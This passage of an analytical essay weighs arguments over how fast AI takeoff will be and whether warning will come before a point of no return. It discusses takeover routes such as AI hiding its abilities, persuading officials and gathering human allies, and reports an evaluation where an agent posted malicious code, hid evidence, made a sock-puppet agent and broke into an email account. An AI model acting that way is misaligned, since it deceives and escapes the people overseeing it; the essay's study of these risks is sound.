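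Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, and skill at science would have helped little with either. Simple changes that would have made them much better at science could therefore go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, although the products are no better. AI developers want useful systems and constantly test for usefulness, so they should find such easy gains early and in small steps.

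Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows what is possible. Evolution selected human ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brain could also master nuclear physics. So some designs gain a huge range of new abilities from a small addition, whatever they were selected for. He conceded that selecting directly for generality should change the shape of the curve.

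Christiano has the stronger argument, though not by as much as Alexander thought. He explains why the jump in evolution need not recur in AI, and a single case was not strong evidence anyway. But developers can want a useful system without knowing which changes will produce one, so even a company that badly wants a tenfold improvement can miss it for years if nobody has had the idea.

### The exchange of 2021

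In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a long commentary on "Takeoff Speeds", then argued about it with Christiano in an online chat. Yudkowsky accepted that historians could always find a smooth curve afterwards, but denied that the curve would have warned anyone at the time.

One reason gradual progress may not give ample warning is that people may not identify the measure on which it looks smooth until later. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The same tripling leads only to a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but changes everything in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

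Even with a good measure, people may not know what a given score means in practice. Matthew Barnett, a reader of Alexander's essay, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next word of a text. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that no one had been able to tell from the trend at which score a model would stop being a toy and become useful. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that forecasters could identify such thresholds from the curves only if they had already watched the same thing happen on a few other planets.

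Christiano called this "totally bogus". He said that if Yudkowsky disliked perplexity, he could choose another measure, such as how much people pay for AI or which jobs it does, and Christiano would predict gradual change in that too. On danger itself, he argued that if some system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, a system from years earlier could have done it in a month and would have taken off first.

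This is a good reply to the charge that gradualism predicts nothing, but it doesn't fully support the claim that people will have ample warning. To prepare in time, people need to know roughly where on the curve the danger begins. Someone walking down a smooth beach in the dark knows the next step will be only slightly lower than the last, but may not know how far away the water is. Christiano can say that some dangerous ability will appear in weak forms first, but whether people recognise those forms as dangerous depends on what they look like.

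They also disagreed about AI that improves AI. Christiano held that there will be a system that is mediocre at this before there is one that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the analogy of a nuclear reactor, in which a tiny difference in design can determine whether the chain reaction dies out or explodes. Each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor must be above 1 for their number to grow. Starting with a million neutrons, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 45 after 10,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001 produces about 22 billion.

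Alexander found the comparison confusing, because nothing in AI research obviously corresponds to losing neutrons. Improvements don't vanish if the next one is slow to arrive. He also noted that AI was already helping programmers a little by 2021, with no explosion. Christiano imagined a gradual build-up, in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field, doubles it again six months later and again three months after that. But the times after the first doubling add up to 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …, or 12 months, so people who waited for the first doubling before acting would have only a year.

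Yudkowsky's remaining objections concerned the world around the technology:

- Regulation could keep AI's effects out of the output figures. He noted that designing a vaccine already took about a day, and that the rest of the time went on getting permission to use it. An AI that seized power would not wait for permission. Christiano replied that factories, robots, solar panels and chips left plenty of room for growth, and that some countries would allow it.
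- A capable AI might hide what it can do. One that expected its makers to notice 5 per cent of its plotting would not plot at all, so they might see nothing until it could hide everything.
- Important advances often come from outside the places where most of the money goes. Nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 per cent of its ideas and carried a tenth of its transactions. Christiano thought that surprises like AlphaGo came from fields where few people were competing, and that once companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, rivals would fill in the gaps.

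Events have supported Christiano on the last point. Since 2021, several heavily funded companies have been improving the same broad kind of system and watching each other closely. The first two points remain open and, if correct, would weaken his output test more than his belief in gradual progress.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people would use a warning if they got one. Christiano had written that by the time AI was extremely capable, probably everyone would already be "freaking out". Yudkowsky asked whether he meant the way people were freaking out about COVID-19, when drug regulators kept to their usual pace and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories. This objection applies even if progress is smooth and the evidence is plain. Christiano acknowledged in his caveat about dropping the ball that it might be right.

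Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find predictions on which they differed, and mostly failed, because both expected steady growth until near the end. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before a catastrophe, but noted that this might come too late to help. They later agreed on a small bet about whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky thought a little more likely than Christiano did. AI systems reached it in July 2025, which is evidence that progress is faster than Christiano expected, but little evidence about whether it comes in jumps.

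Alexander judged that Christiano had won. At the time, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's output test a 69 per cent chance of coming true, though the debate had moved them about four points towards Yudkowsky.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, people start to use the products, and organisations change how they work to get the benefit. Faster invention does little to speed up the later stages. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

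Adoption tends to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Failures like this make hospitals careful about the next tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety depends on a distinction between intelligence and power. A system has power when it can change the world, and they think it mostly gets that power from people who deploy it and give it access to money, machines or data. People grant this access gradually, as a system proves reliable. A system that badly misread its instructions would fail in many small ways before anyone let it run something important, and its owners would fix it or drop it. Society would therefore meet the problems while they were still reversible. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor favour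 making institutions more resilient over restricting who may build advanced AI.

Many people now combine this view with short forecasts for AGI. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that people who worry little about AI often expect AGI within a few years but a transformed world only much later. She suggests comparing expectations by asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics would make each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists in those fields. There would be time to watch and adjust if the answer were one or two, but not if it were fifty.

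Slow adoption and Christiano's argument don't fit together well, although both are used as reasons to expect a warning. Christiano expects weaker AI to give that warning by transforming the economy, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economy to change slowly and see the slowness as protection. A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI*, an essay by the economist Eli Dourado, pointed out that slow adoption is evidence that gradual progress will have few visible economic effects, not that AI's abilities will improve slowly. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, AI could become very capable while world output grows at its usual rate, and the warning Christiano expects would not appear until late.

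The adoption argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories and weakest for AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research on the day they finish it. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. AI is therefore spreading quickly in the one industry where using it speeds up AI development.

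AI systems also sometimes gain access that people haven't given them. In a 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete its task. When the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*. Limits on deployment alone would not have contained the agent, because it gained access that nobody had decided to give it, though Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this is the kind of early failure they expect, visible and well short of disaster.

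Some defenders of this view rely less on institutions. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's estimate concerns AI that does AI research, and does not cover how quickly such AI would lead to systems that outdo top experts at nearly everything. That step may need data from fields outside AI research, which takes time to collect. If so, there would be a period with superhuman AI researchers but no general superintelligence, which people could use to prepare.

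Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed their claim in a joint article with Kokotajlo and others who expect much faster change. They agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it soon. Their reassurance covers the period before such a system, and how long that period will last is an open question.

### Moving faster to gain time

Some people have concluded from Christiano's picture that developers should hurry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that many at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that AGI would come soon and progress beyond it would be gradual. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the best case its two authors could find for this view, though neither fully accepts it.

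The case depends on compute overhang, which is existing computing power that a new method could use at once. If developers hold back while factories keep making chips, unused computing power builds up, and whoever resumes can make a sudden leap. Developing AI early uses up that power in smaller steps. Coordination may also be easier early on, while a handful of mostly Western companies lead the field and several of them take the danger seriously.

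The other premise is that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can experiment on powerful systems, lawmakers can respond to something concrete, and each generation of AI can help make the next one safe. One commenter guessed that a six-month pause would mean three fewer months later, when AI was more advanced. The pause would then be a mistake if the later months were more than twice as valuable, and another commenter put them at ten times as valuable for alignment research. Both figures are guesses, but anyone recommending for or against such a pause would have to estimate them.

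Critics replied that nobody can choose a slow takeoff. The speed may depend mostly on the technology, in which case hurrying brings AGI sooner without slowing the takeoff. A defender answered with an example of two equally likely worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and hurrying cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1 per cent to zero. In the second, overhang matters and alignment is merely tricky, and hurrying raises the chance from 5 per cent to 50. The average chance of survival is 25 per cent with hurrying and 3 per cent without. With those numbers, hurrying is better unless the first world is about 98 per cent likely, but the result comes almost entirely from the jump from 5 to 50, for which the defender offered no evidence.

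The larger weakness is that the plan gives up time that is certain now in exchange for later time that helps only if people use it well. It assumes that leading companies would slow down together once a test showed a dangerous ability. Another commenter expected outsiders to suspect that AI companies favoured the argument because it suited them. That suspicion would make the necessary cooperation harder to get, even if the argument is right.

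### What Christiano said in 2026

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he said at the time that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He began with what he called the most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

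By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. In an interview that month, published in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down.

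Christiano still expects AI to take over AI research step by step, and has not adopted Yudkowsky's view of takeoff. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the world Christiano describes remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, apart from the dates. Christiano did get a warning. He told the Toronto audience that in the previous three to six months the field had produced "roughly the things we might expect to see" shortly before something really bad.

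But the warning did not come from world output, the sign his 2018 test relied on. Output is nowhere near doubling in four years, and if superintelligence arrived within one year, it would arrive before that doubling. The test might still come true afterwards, if new factories took several years to build, but too late to serve as a warning. His 2021 illustration, in which a first doubling of research speed left 12 months, is closer to what he now fears. METR estimates that one company is at roughly that first doubling, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and nobody knows whether the later doublings will come as quickly as in his illustration.

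Gradual progress can therefore give a warning without making anyone safe. It has convinced Christiano, who was watching closely and knew what to look for, but Tadepalli's reply shows that it has not convinced everyone who is well informed, so it does not yet count as clear evidence. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that both AI experts and forecasters with excellent records had expected less.

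Christiano also doubts that developers and governments would notice in time if things started to go wrong. He wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying "they should stop that right now". His reason is that a company that built a dangerous system and then decided to hold it back could still lose it to thieves, who might release it. Good security takes time to build, and the company would need to have it in place before seeing the evidence that made it want to stop.

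## The view that the chance to act may pass before the evidence is visible

Christiano got his warning in 2026 from progress in AI research, while world output kept growing at its usual rate. Kokotajlo (2020) had already argued, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, that output was the wrong thing to watch. He thought it reasonably likely that the point of no return would come before AI made the world economy grow noticeably faster, meaning about 9 per cent a year, roughly three times the current rate. He was responding to a common reassurance that AI able to transform the world must be at least five years away, because otherwise it would already be adding something to growth.

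### Two delayed effects

Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of what AI can do, and each would follow its cause after a delay. Let T₁ be the date when AI gains the abilities that speed up the economy, and D₁ the time these take to show in output. Let T₂ and D₂ be the same quantities for the abilities that bring about the point of no return. Growth then speeds up at T₁ + D₁, the point of no return comes at T₂ + D₂, and growth is a useful warning only if

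T₁ + D₁ + R < T₂ + D₂

where R is still the time a response takes. Anyone who relies on growth as a signal has to believe something fairly specific about both sets of abilities and both delays, and Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on them.

Suppose that in 2030 AI gains both the abilities needed for an economic boom and those needed for a political takeover. If new products and factories take five years to raise output and a takeover takes one year, the point of no return comes in 2031 and the boom in 2035. The point of no return might still come first if progress is gradual. If developers need two more years to get from the first set of abilities to the second, it comes in 2033, two years before the boom. Kokotajlo calls a case like this a "sonic boom" because research has moved on to something more dangerous before the effects of earlier research reach the economy.

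There is some evidence that D₁ is long. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, quoted a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on technologies with very broad uses, such as the steam engine and the computer. The cost of reorganising, which delayed the gains from electric motors, can even reduce output at first, so someone watching output for signs of such a technology might see a slump.

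Christiano answered that AI products will take much less time to develop than past products. Companies could then deploy each generation widely and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind. Christiano's argument seems right for software that does office work, which a company can install over a weekend, but less convincing for robots and factories.

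Kokotajlo also argued that growth is a poor signal whether the AI skills that matter for power arrive close together or far apart. If they arrive close together, AI goes quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well, and growth accelerates too late to serve as a warning. If they arrive far apart, the skills that speed up growth could come before or after the ones that bring about the point of no return. But the second case shows only that the order is uncertain, and Kokotajlo says in the essay that the point of no return might also come years after growth accelerates. When he reviewed the essay a year later, he wrote that the point of no return would probably come first. That stronger claim depends on how plausible the particular routes to that point are.

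### How it could happen

AI might become good at politics or war before it can automate a whole economy. People have often been wrong about which skills would be hard to automate. Politics and war can also move faster than business, where a newcomer has to build factories and compete with firms that paid for theirs long ago. Kokotajlo later asked Christiano about this route, which Christiano took to mean that AI lets a small group of people take over the rest of the world before growth accelerates. Christiano gave it a probability of about 10 per cent. He thought the main advantage of this route was that a takeover requires fewer people to adopt the technology.

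High costs could produce the same order of events. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. A government or a large company could afford to spend a million dollars a day, or $365 million a year, on a system that served as a brilliant political adviser, but nobody would pay that to replace an accountant. Kokotajlo also imagines a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. If the price fell fourfold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate for a fixed task, it would take nearly four years to reach $50 an hour. During those years the system could influence a few important decisions while doing almost none of the economy's work.

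Kokotajlo points out that an AI might not need to take power, because once it has neutralised the people who would stop it, delay works in its favour. If a faulty safety method produced the AI, the AI has to convince those in charge that the method worked and that the critics are paranoid, which plenty of respected people will already be saying. A company that dismisses the risk could likewise use an AI with no goals of its own to win the argument.

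Christiano asked why this route needs AI, since public opinion could turn against concern about safety without it. I think the objection is fair, but it mostly shows that ordinary politics can also bring about a point of no return. The route has also weakened since 2020, when Kokotajlo could describe the opposition as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who wrote blog posts. By 2026 the opposition included a government institute that tests new models and a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit, which makes it harder to sideline.

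Growth could also stay low because, in something like a cold war, whoever has the best AI might not sell most of their best research. Christiano put the chance of this at about 5 per cent, because a country that hoarded its technology would need a very large lead to stay ahead of a rival that used it to grow. Another participant in the exchange suggested that projects would have good reasons to hold back even with a small lead if that lead depended on researchers who would not change sides for money, or if selling the technology might show rivals how it works.

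In Kokotajlo's last main route, persuasion tools ruin public debate. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that, at some point before growth accelerated, AI would on balance make influential people's beliefs less accurate. He thought a large or lasting effect was less likely. So far the route looks less likely than it did. In a 2026 exchange on Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo confirmed that a remark that AI propaganda was less effective than feared referred to a scenario he wrote in 2021.

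He also mentions weapons. Causing a catastrophe may be easier than speeding up the world economy, and he thought dozens of actors could already cause a catastrophe while none could speed up the economy. "Dozens" seems high, given that nine countries have nuclear weapons, but the comparison holds for those nine.

### How many abilities a takeover needs

One objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a disaster, so at least some extra growth should come first. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, a version of the essay with replies to objections, Kokotajlo answers that a few useful abilities are not enough to accelerate growth. AI might have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30 per cent, and by then it could well have automated enough to make at least one point of no return possible.

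How good this reply is depends on how many abilities a takeover needs. Suppose there are five routes to takeover, each needing one ability, and there is a 30 per cent chance that AI has automated any given ability. The chance that at least one route is open is then 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If each route needs three abilities, the chance that a given route is open falls to 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the five is open falls to about 13 per cent. These figures treat the abilities as independent, which they surely aren't. Kokotajlo's routes of persuasion and neutralised opposition seem like they might need only one or two abilities, while a military takeover seems to need many, including several that would also be useful in a factory.

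Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of the leading AI companies is a much better signal than output. Investors pay for what they expect, so prices can rise years before growth does. But a high valuation mainly shows that investors expect profits, and gives little indication of how close the danger is.

Christiano's broader complaint concerned the idea of a point of no return itself, since its date depends on what people could have done. If nobody ever does anything out of the ordinary, the outcome might have been settled long before anyone built AI. If people could somehow summon unprecedented political will, he would expect growth of over 100 per cent a year before it was too late. He did not think any reasonable definition made it very likely that the point of no return would come before the economy clearly accelerated. (He described his percentages as made up on the spot.)

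This limits Kokotajlo's claim, since a government with enough political will could probably still act after a boom began. But few people expect governments to show unprecedented will, and someone deciding what to do now has to plan for the will governments are likely to show. If the point of no return is judged on that basis, it comes earlier, and growth is less likely to come before it.

### European conquest

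Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a precedent. He writes that by 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still close to its ancient trend. The industrial revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth only picked up strongly around 1850. If the rest of the world had waited for global growth to speed up before worrying about Europe, it would have been at least a century late.

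The conquests also bear on how small a force can win. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a 2020 talk, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process, in which a small force wins a battle, attracts allies and uses them in the next one. If an AI starting out in a laboratory could do the same, it would not have to be stronger than everybody else combined, and so might not need the godlike technology that some people assume it would. Kokotajlo put the native share of Cortés's army at 98 per cent. The Spaniards had better equipment, but some of them exchanged metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and they came close to being wiped out several times.

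Some critics of this history argue that disease was the main reason for the European conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in the Portuguese conquests around the Indian Ocean. He at first added a caveat about times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long history books. Others point out that the Portuguese mostly conquered ports, that their hold on the coast was tenuous, and that they achieved little in Japan and even less in China.

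Christiano objected to the economic part of the argument, saying that growth in the leading countries was already strange by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 per cent between 1500 and 1700. Even the lower rate was extraordinary by ancient standards. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, whereas the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. An observer with good British statistics could therefore have seen that a change was coming.

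Kokotajlo answered that, by his figures for world output, an observer would first have suspected a new era around 1700, when it was already too late. But he agreed that growth in the most advanced countries is a better signal than world growth, and that the case supported his view less than he had thought. The two disagreed less than it had seemed. Christiano said the modern equivalent of this history would be American output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7, with the change becoming unmistakable only at the end, and that this would not surprise him.

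The date of 1700 is also too early for much of the world. China was still a powerful independent empire, and the East India Company did not win the battle that gave it control of Bengal until 1757. Japan still had time to respond in the 1850s, when Western warships forced it to open its ports. It adopted Western industry and weapons and stayed independent. The early conquests of Mexico and Peru support Kokotajlo best, since the local rulers there had months or a few years to respond.

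Those rulers could see the danger, however. The Aztecs had armed strangers in their capital, but they lacked experience of such people and time to learn. Figures for world output would not have helped them much. So the analogy gives a good reason not to rely on economic growth as evidence, but it doesn't show that people will lack other evidence.

Commenters on the talk noted that the Spaniards at first left local elites in place and ruled through them, and that direct control took a very long time (the last native rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933). An AI that gained influence through human allies might also leave ministers and chief executives in their posts for years. People looking for a change of government would then see none, even if it was already too late to reverse the AI's influence.

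### Five features of a takeoff

If growth is a poor measure of how gradual takeoff is, something has to replace it. Kokotajlo proposes looking at the period that leads up to the first major potential point of no return, and calling takeoff slower the more it has of five features:

- **Warning shots.** Smaller failures come before catastrophic ones, and people can learn from them.
- **Variety of systems.** The important AIs differ from one another, instead of all being adjusted copies of the same model.
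- **Awareness of risk.** Many more people are worried about AI, and they are much more worried than before.
- **Spread of ability.** Many projects are making progress, not just a few.
- **General upheaval.** Important things are happening fast, and new technologies have made the world strange.

Two invented futures show how poorly Christiano's output test can match the warning people get before the point of no return. In one, weaker AI systems have been enormously profitable for years, everyone is alarmed and there have been many warning shots. But new technology takes years to spread, and an AGI with goals of its own needs much less time to neutralise its opponents, so the point of no return passes while growth is still normal. Growth later jumps from 3 per cent a year to 300 per cent, so this future fails the output test even though people had most of the warning they could want.

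In the other future, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds the $10,000-an-hour system. It is bad at handling objects but good at science and at predicting people, and it soon neutralises its opponents. High costs and leftover restrictions then hold the economy back, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, although hardly anyone had a chance to react.

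The five features are closer than growth to what people want from a gradual takeoff, which is a chance to notice and fix problems. They are harder to measure, as Kokotajlo admits, but he prefers a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one. One reader suggested adding foreseeability, meaning that nobody builds an AI with a dramatic ability that most influential people think is very unlikely to appear within a year. Kokotajlo liked the idea, and it is probably the closest of all these features to E because it concerns what people believe beforehand.

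A more awkward problem with using his definition as a guide to action is that the period that matters ends at the point of no return, so nobody can be sure they are in it until it is over. People can still ask whether each feature on the list is present today, but they can't tell from the list how much time is left. Awareness of risk, for example, might come ten years before the point of no return or ten weeks before.

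### Putting numbers on the gaps

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2034. Alexander then estimates how long after AGI other milestones will come, assuming no international pause and no catastrophe such as a nuclear war.

| Time from AGI to | 25% chance of less than | 50% chance of less than | 75% chance of less than |
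|---|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no estimate |
| AI that could make a century of technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| The point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander defines the point of no return as the time when people no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wants to eliminate humanity. This will often be later than Kokotajlo's point of no return. In Kokotajlo's example of the contained system, it is already too late by Kokotajlo's definition, although people could still switch off every AI in existence. Alexander expects the point of no return to require either superhuman AI already in wide use or a much more capable AI that is less widespread. He calls his figures for it a "hand-wavey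 attempt to multiply some of the others".

In the future he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, and economic output rises sharply in the late 2030s and early 2040s, at about the same time as the point of no return. Even someone who shares his fairly slow timeline should therefore not expect a boom to give much warning.

Superhuman AI might be a better signal. Alexander's medians put it four years after AGI and the point of no return ten years after AGI, but the median time between them isn't necessarily six years. For example, the medians would be the same if there were three equally likely futures in which superhuman AI takes 1, 4 or 10 years and the point of no return takes 3, 10 or 50. If the short times occur together and the long times occur together, superhuman AI arrives 2, 6 or 40 years before the point of no return, with a median lead time of 6 years. But if superhuman AI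 takes 4 years in the future where the point of no return takes 3, 10 years where it takes 10, and 1 year where it takes 50, the lead times are −1, 0 and 49 years. The median lead time is then zero, although the original medians are still 4 and 10.

(Alexander draws a similar inference himself. Because his median for superhuman AI is shorter than his median for AI doing half of knowledge work, he concludes that superhuman AI comes first in most futures. He may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the medians.)

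The correlation between the gaps matters. One reader of Astral Codex Ten multiplied Alexander's 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027 by his 25 per cent chance that AI would take over half of knowledge work within three years of AGI, and got a one-in-sixteen chance that both would happen by 2030. Multiplying is correct only if the two are independent. If whatever brought AGI early also made it spread fast, the chance of both could be as high as one in four. Even with independence, one in sixteen would be too low, because AI could also take over half of knowledge work by 2030 if AGI arrived in 2028 and adoption took only two years.

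The same method gives a rough answer for the lead time if the two gaps are treated as independent. The chance that the point of no return takes less than 3 years while superhuman AI takes more than 4 is 12.5 per cent. The chance that the point of no return takes between 3 and 10 years while superhuman AI takes more than 10 is another 6.25 per cent. So the chance that the point of no return comes before superhuman AI is at least 19 per cent, and probably higher, since these figures leave out the cases where both gaps fall in overlapping ranges.

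The two gaps are probably not independent, though. AI that speeds up AI research would shorten both, and a shortage of computing power would lengthen both. On Alexander's account, superhuman AI also usually helps bring about the point of no return. These links make it much more likely that superhuman AI comes first, but they don't make the lead time long. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the point of no return comes within three years of AGI. Superhuman AI arrives some time after AGI, so in those cases the lead time is under three years, whatever the correlation. A government that needs three years to respond would be too late at least a quarter of the time, even if everyone recognised superhuman AI on the day it arrived.

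If people accepted AGI itself as clear evidence, they would have a median of ten years to act instead, though still a one-in-four chance of having less than three. Sceptics would then have to be convinced by a system that can do most office jobs but does not yet outperform the best people in most fields.

Alexander thinks the easiest path to the point of no return is for AI to become superhuman at persuasion, because it could then talk people out of stopping it. This might happen before AI spreads through the economy and before it is superhuman at much else. He gives no probability for this. AI propaganda has not worked well so far, which is mildly reassuring, but propaganda has to work on millions of strangers, while an AI trying to avoid restrictions might only have to persuade a few dozen officials and executives who already consult it every day. If it succeeded, they would probably think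 they had looked at the evidence and found it reassuring.

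## Whether decisive evidence appears only once AI is already dangerous

Alexander's estimates usually put superhuman AI before the point of no return, which would make its arrival a usable signal. Even if they are right, the signal may come late, because someone who believes in a low ceiling on intelligence has little reason to change their mind until AI passes it. By then, AI may already be capable of great harm.

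AI may have a low ceiling, slightly above the best human experts, or it may have no ceiling nearby and be able to go far beyond them. Either way, it first has to climb from useless to mediocre to expert, so watching it climb does little to show which hypothesis is true. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds of a low ceiling by the probability of that result if the ceiling is low, divided by its probability if there is no ceiling nearby.

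The numbers below are invented. The best human experts score 100, the supposed ceiling is at 110, and the initial probability that the ceiling exists is 50 per cent.

| Result, in order | Probability if low ceiling | Probability if no ceiling nearby | Chance of a low ceiling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches 40 | 95% | 97% | 49% |
| AI reaches 80 | 90% | 94% | 48% |
| AI reaches 100 | 80% | 90% | 45% |
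| AI passes 130 | 1% | 70% | 1% |

AI's whole rise to the level of the best experts moves the chance from 50 per cent to 45, and a single result well above the supposed ceiling then takes it to about 1. (The 1 per cent probability in the last row allows for a faulty test.)

People can also respond by deciding that the ceiling on AI's ability is higher than they thought. Suppose the best human experts score 100, and someone gives a 50 per cent chance to no ceiling nearby and a 10 per cent chance to each of five ceilings, at 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150. If AI passes 110, that rules out only the lowest ceiling, and the chance of no ceiling nearby rises to 56 per cent. If AI passes 130, the chance rises to 71 per cent. AI would have to pass 150 to convince this person completely.

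### What a slowdown would show

Results below human level can be more informative than this, because many ceilings slow growth long before they stop it. In Ord's equation for growth that levels off, a ceiling at 110 would cut AI's growth rate to a fifth of its original value by the time AI scored 88. People would see the slowdown while AI was still weaker than the best humans.

A visible slowdown below human level would be evidence for a low ceiling, though not proof, because a shortage of chips or training data could also cause one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a slowdown has a 40 per cent chance of appearing if the ceiling is low and a 15 per cent chance if there is no ceiling nearby. If the chance of a low ceiling starts at 50 per cent, seeing a slowdown would raise it to 73 per cent, while seeing none would lower it to 41 per cent. The second change is smaller because even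 a low ceiling would have a 60 per cent chance of producing no visible slowdown.

People would therefore get strong early evidence mainly if AI were going to stall, which is when they need it least. So far, most signs suggest that AI is not stalling. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that the length of the computer security tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months, and that the doublings have become faster.

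### Two levels of ability

Evidence that refutes a low ceiling on AI's ability will come before the danger only if AI needs less ability to produce that evidence than to do serious harm.

By definition c lies above the best human experts, and further above them when tests are imprecise, because a narrow win could be luck. The value of d need not be close to their level. Ten thousand copies of a program that hacks about as well as an ordinary professional could do enormous damage without producing a result that refutes any ceiling. But some kinds of harm require several abilities at once or a way past good defences, and either requirement could put d far above human level.

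Whether decisive evidence comes before danger also depends on how people can demonstrate an ability. People can show that a chess program is superhuman by having it play chess, which hurts nobody. Decisive evidence for chess arrived in 1997, and there is no dangerous level of chess ability to worry about. Persuasion is close to the opposite case, because the most convincing way to show that an AI could talk ministers out of restricting it would be to let it try. Researchers can run milder experiments on volunteers, but a sceptic can reasonably doubt that the results apply to people with advisers and a lot at stake.

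The order of c and d can therefore differ between fields, as it did in mathematics and computer security, the two fields with the best evidence from 2026.

### Mathematics

If decisive evidence can come early anywhere, it should be in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof no matter how it was found, and a theorem about prime numbers does no direct harm. Some mathematical results would be harmful, such as a fast method for factoring large numbers, which would break much of the encryption on the internet.

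Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test built by the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a version that Epoch AI had revised in June.

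OpenAI paid for the test and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55 per cent of those it did not. Leaked answers would be expected to produce the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the gap may be chance.

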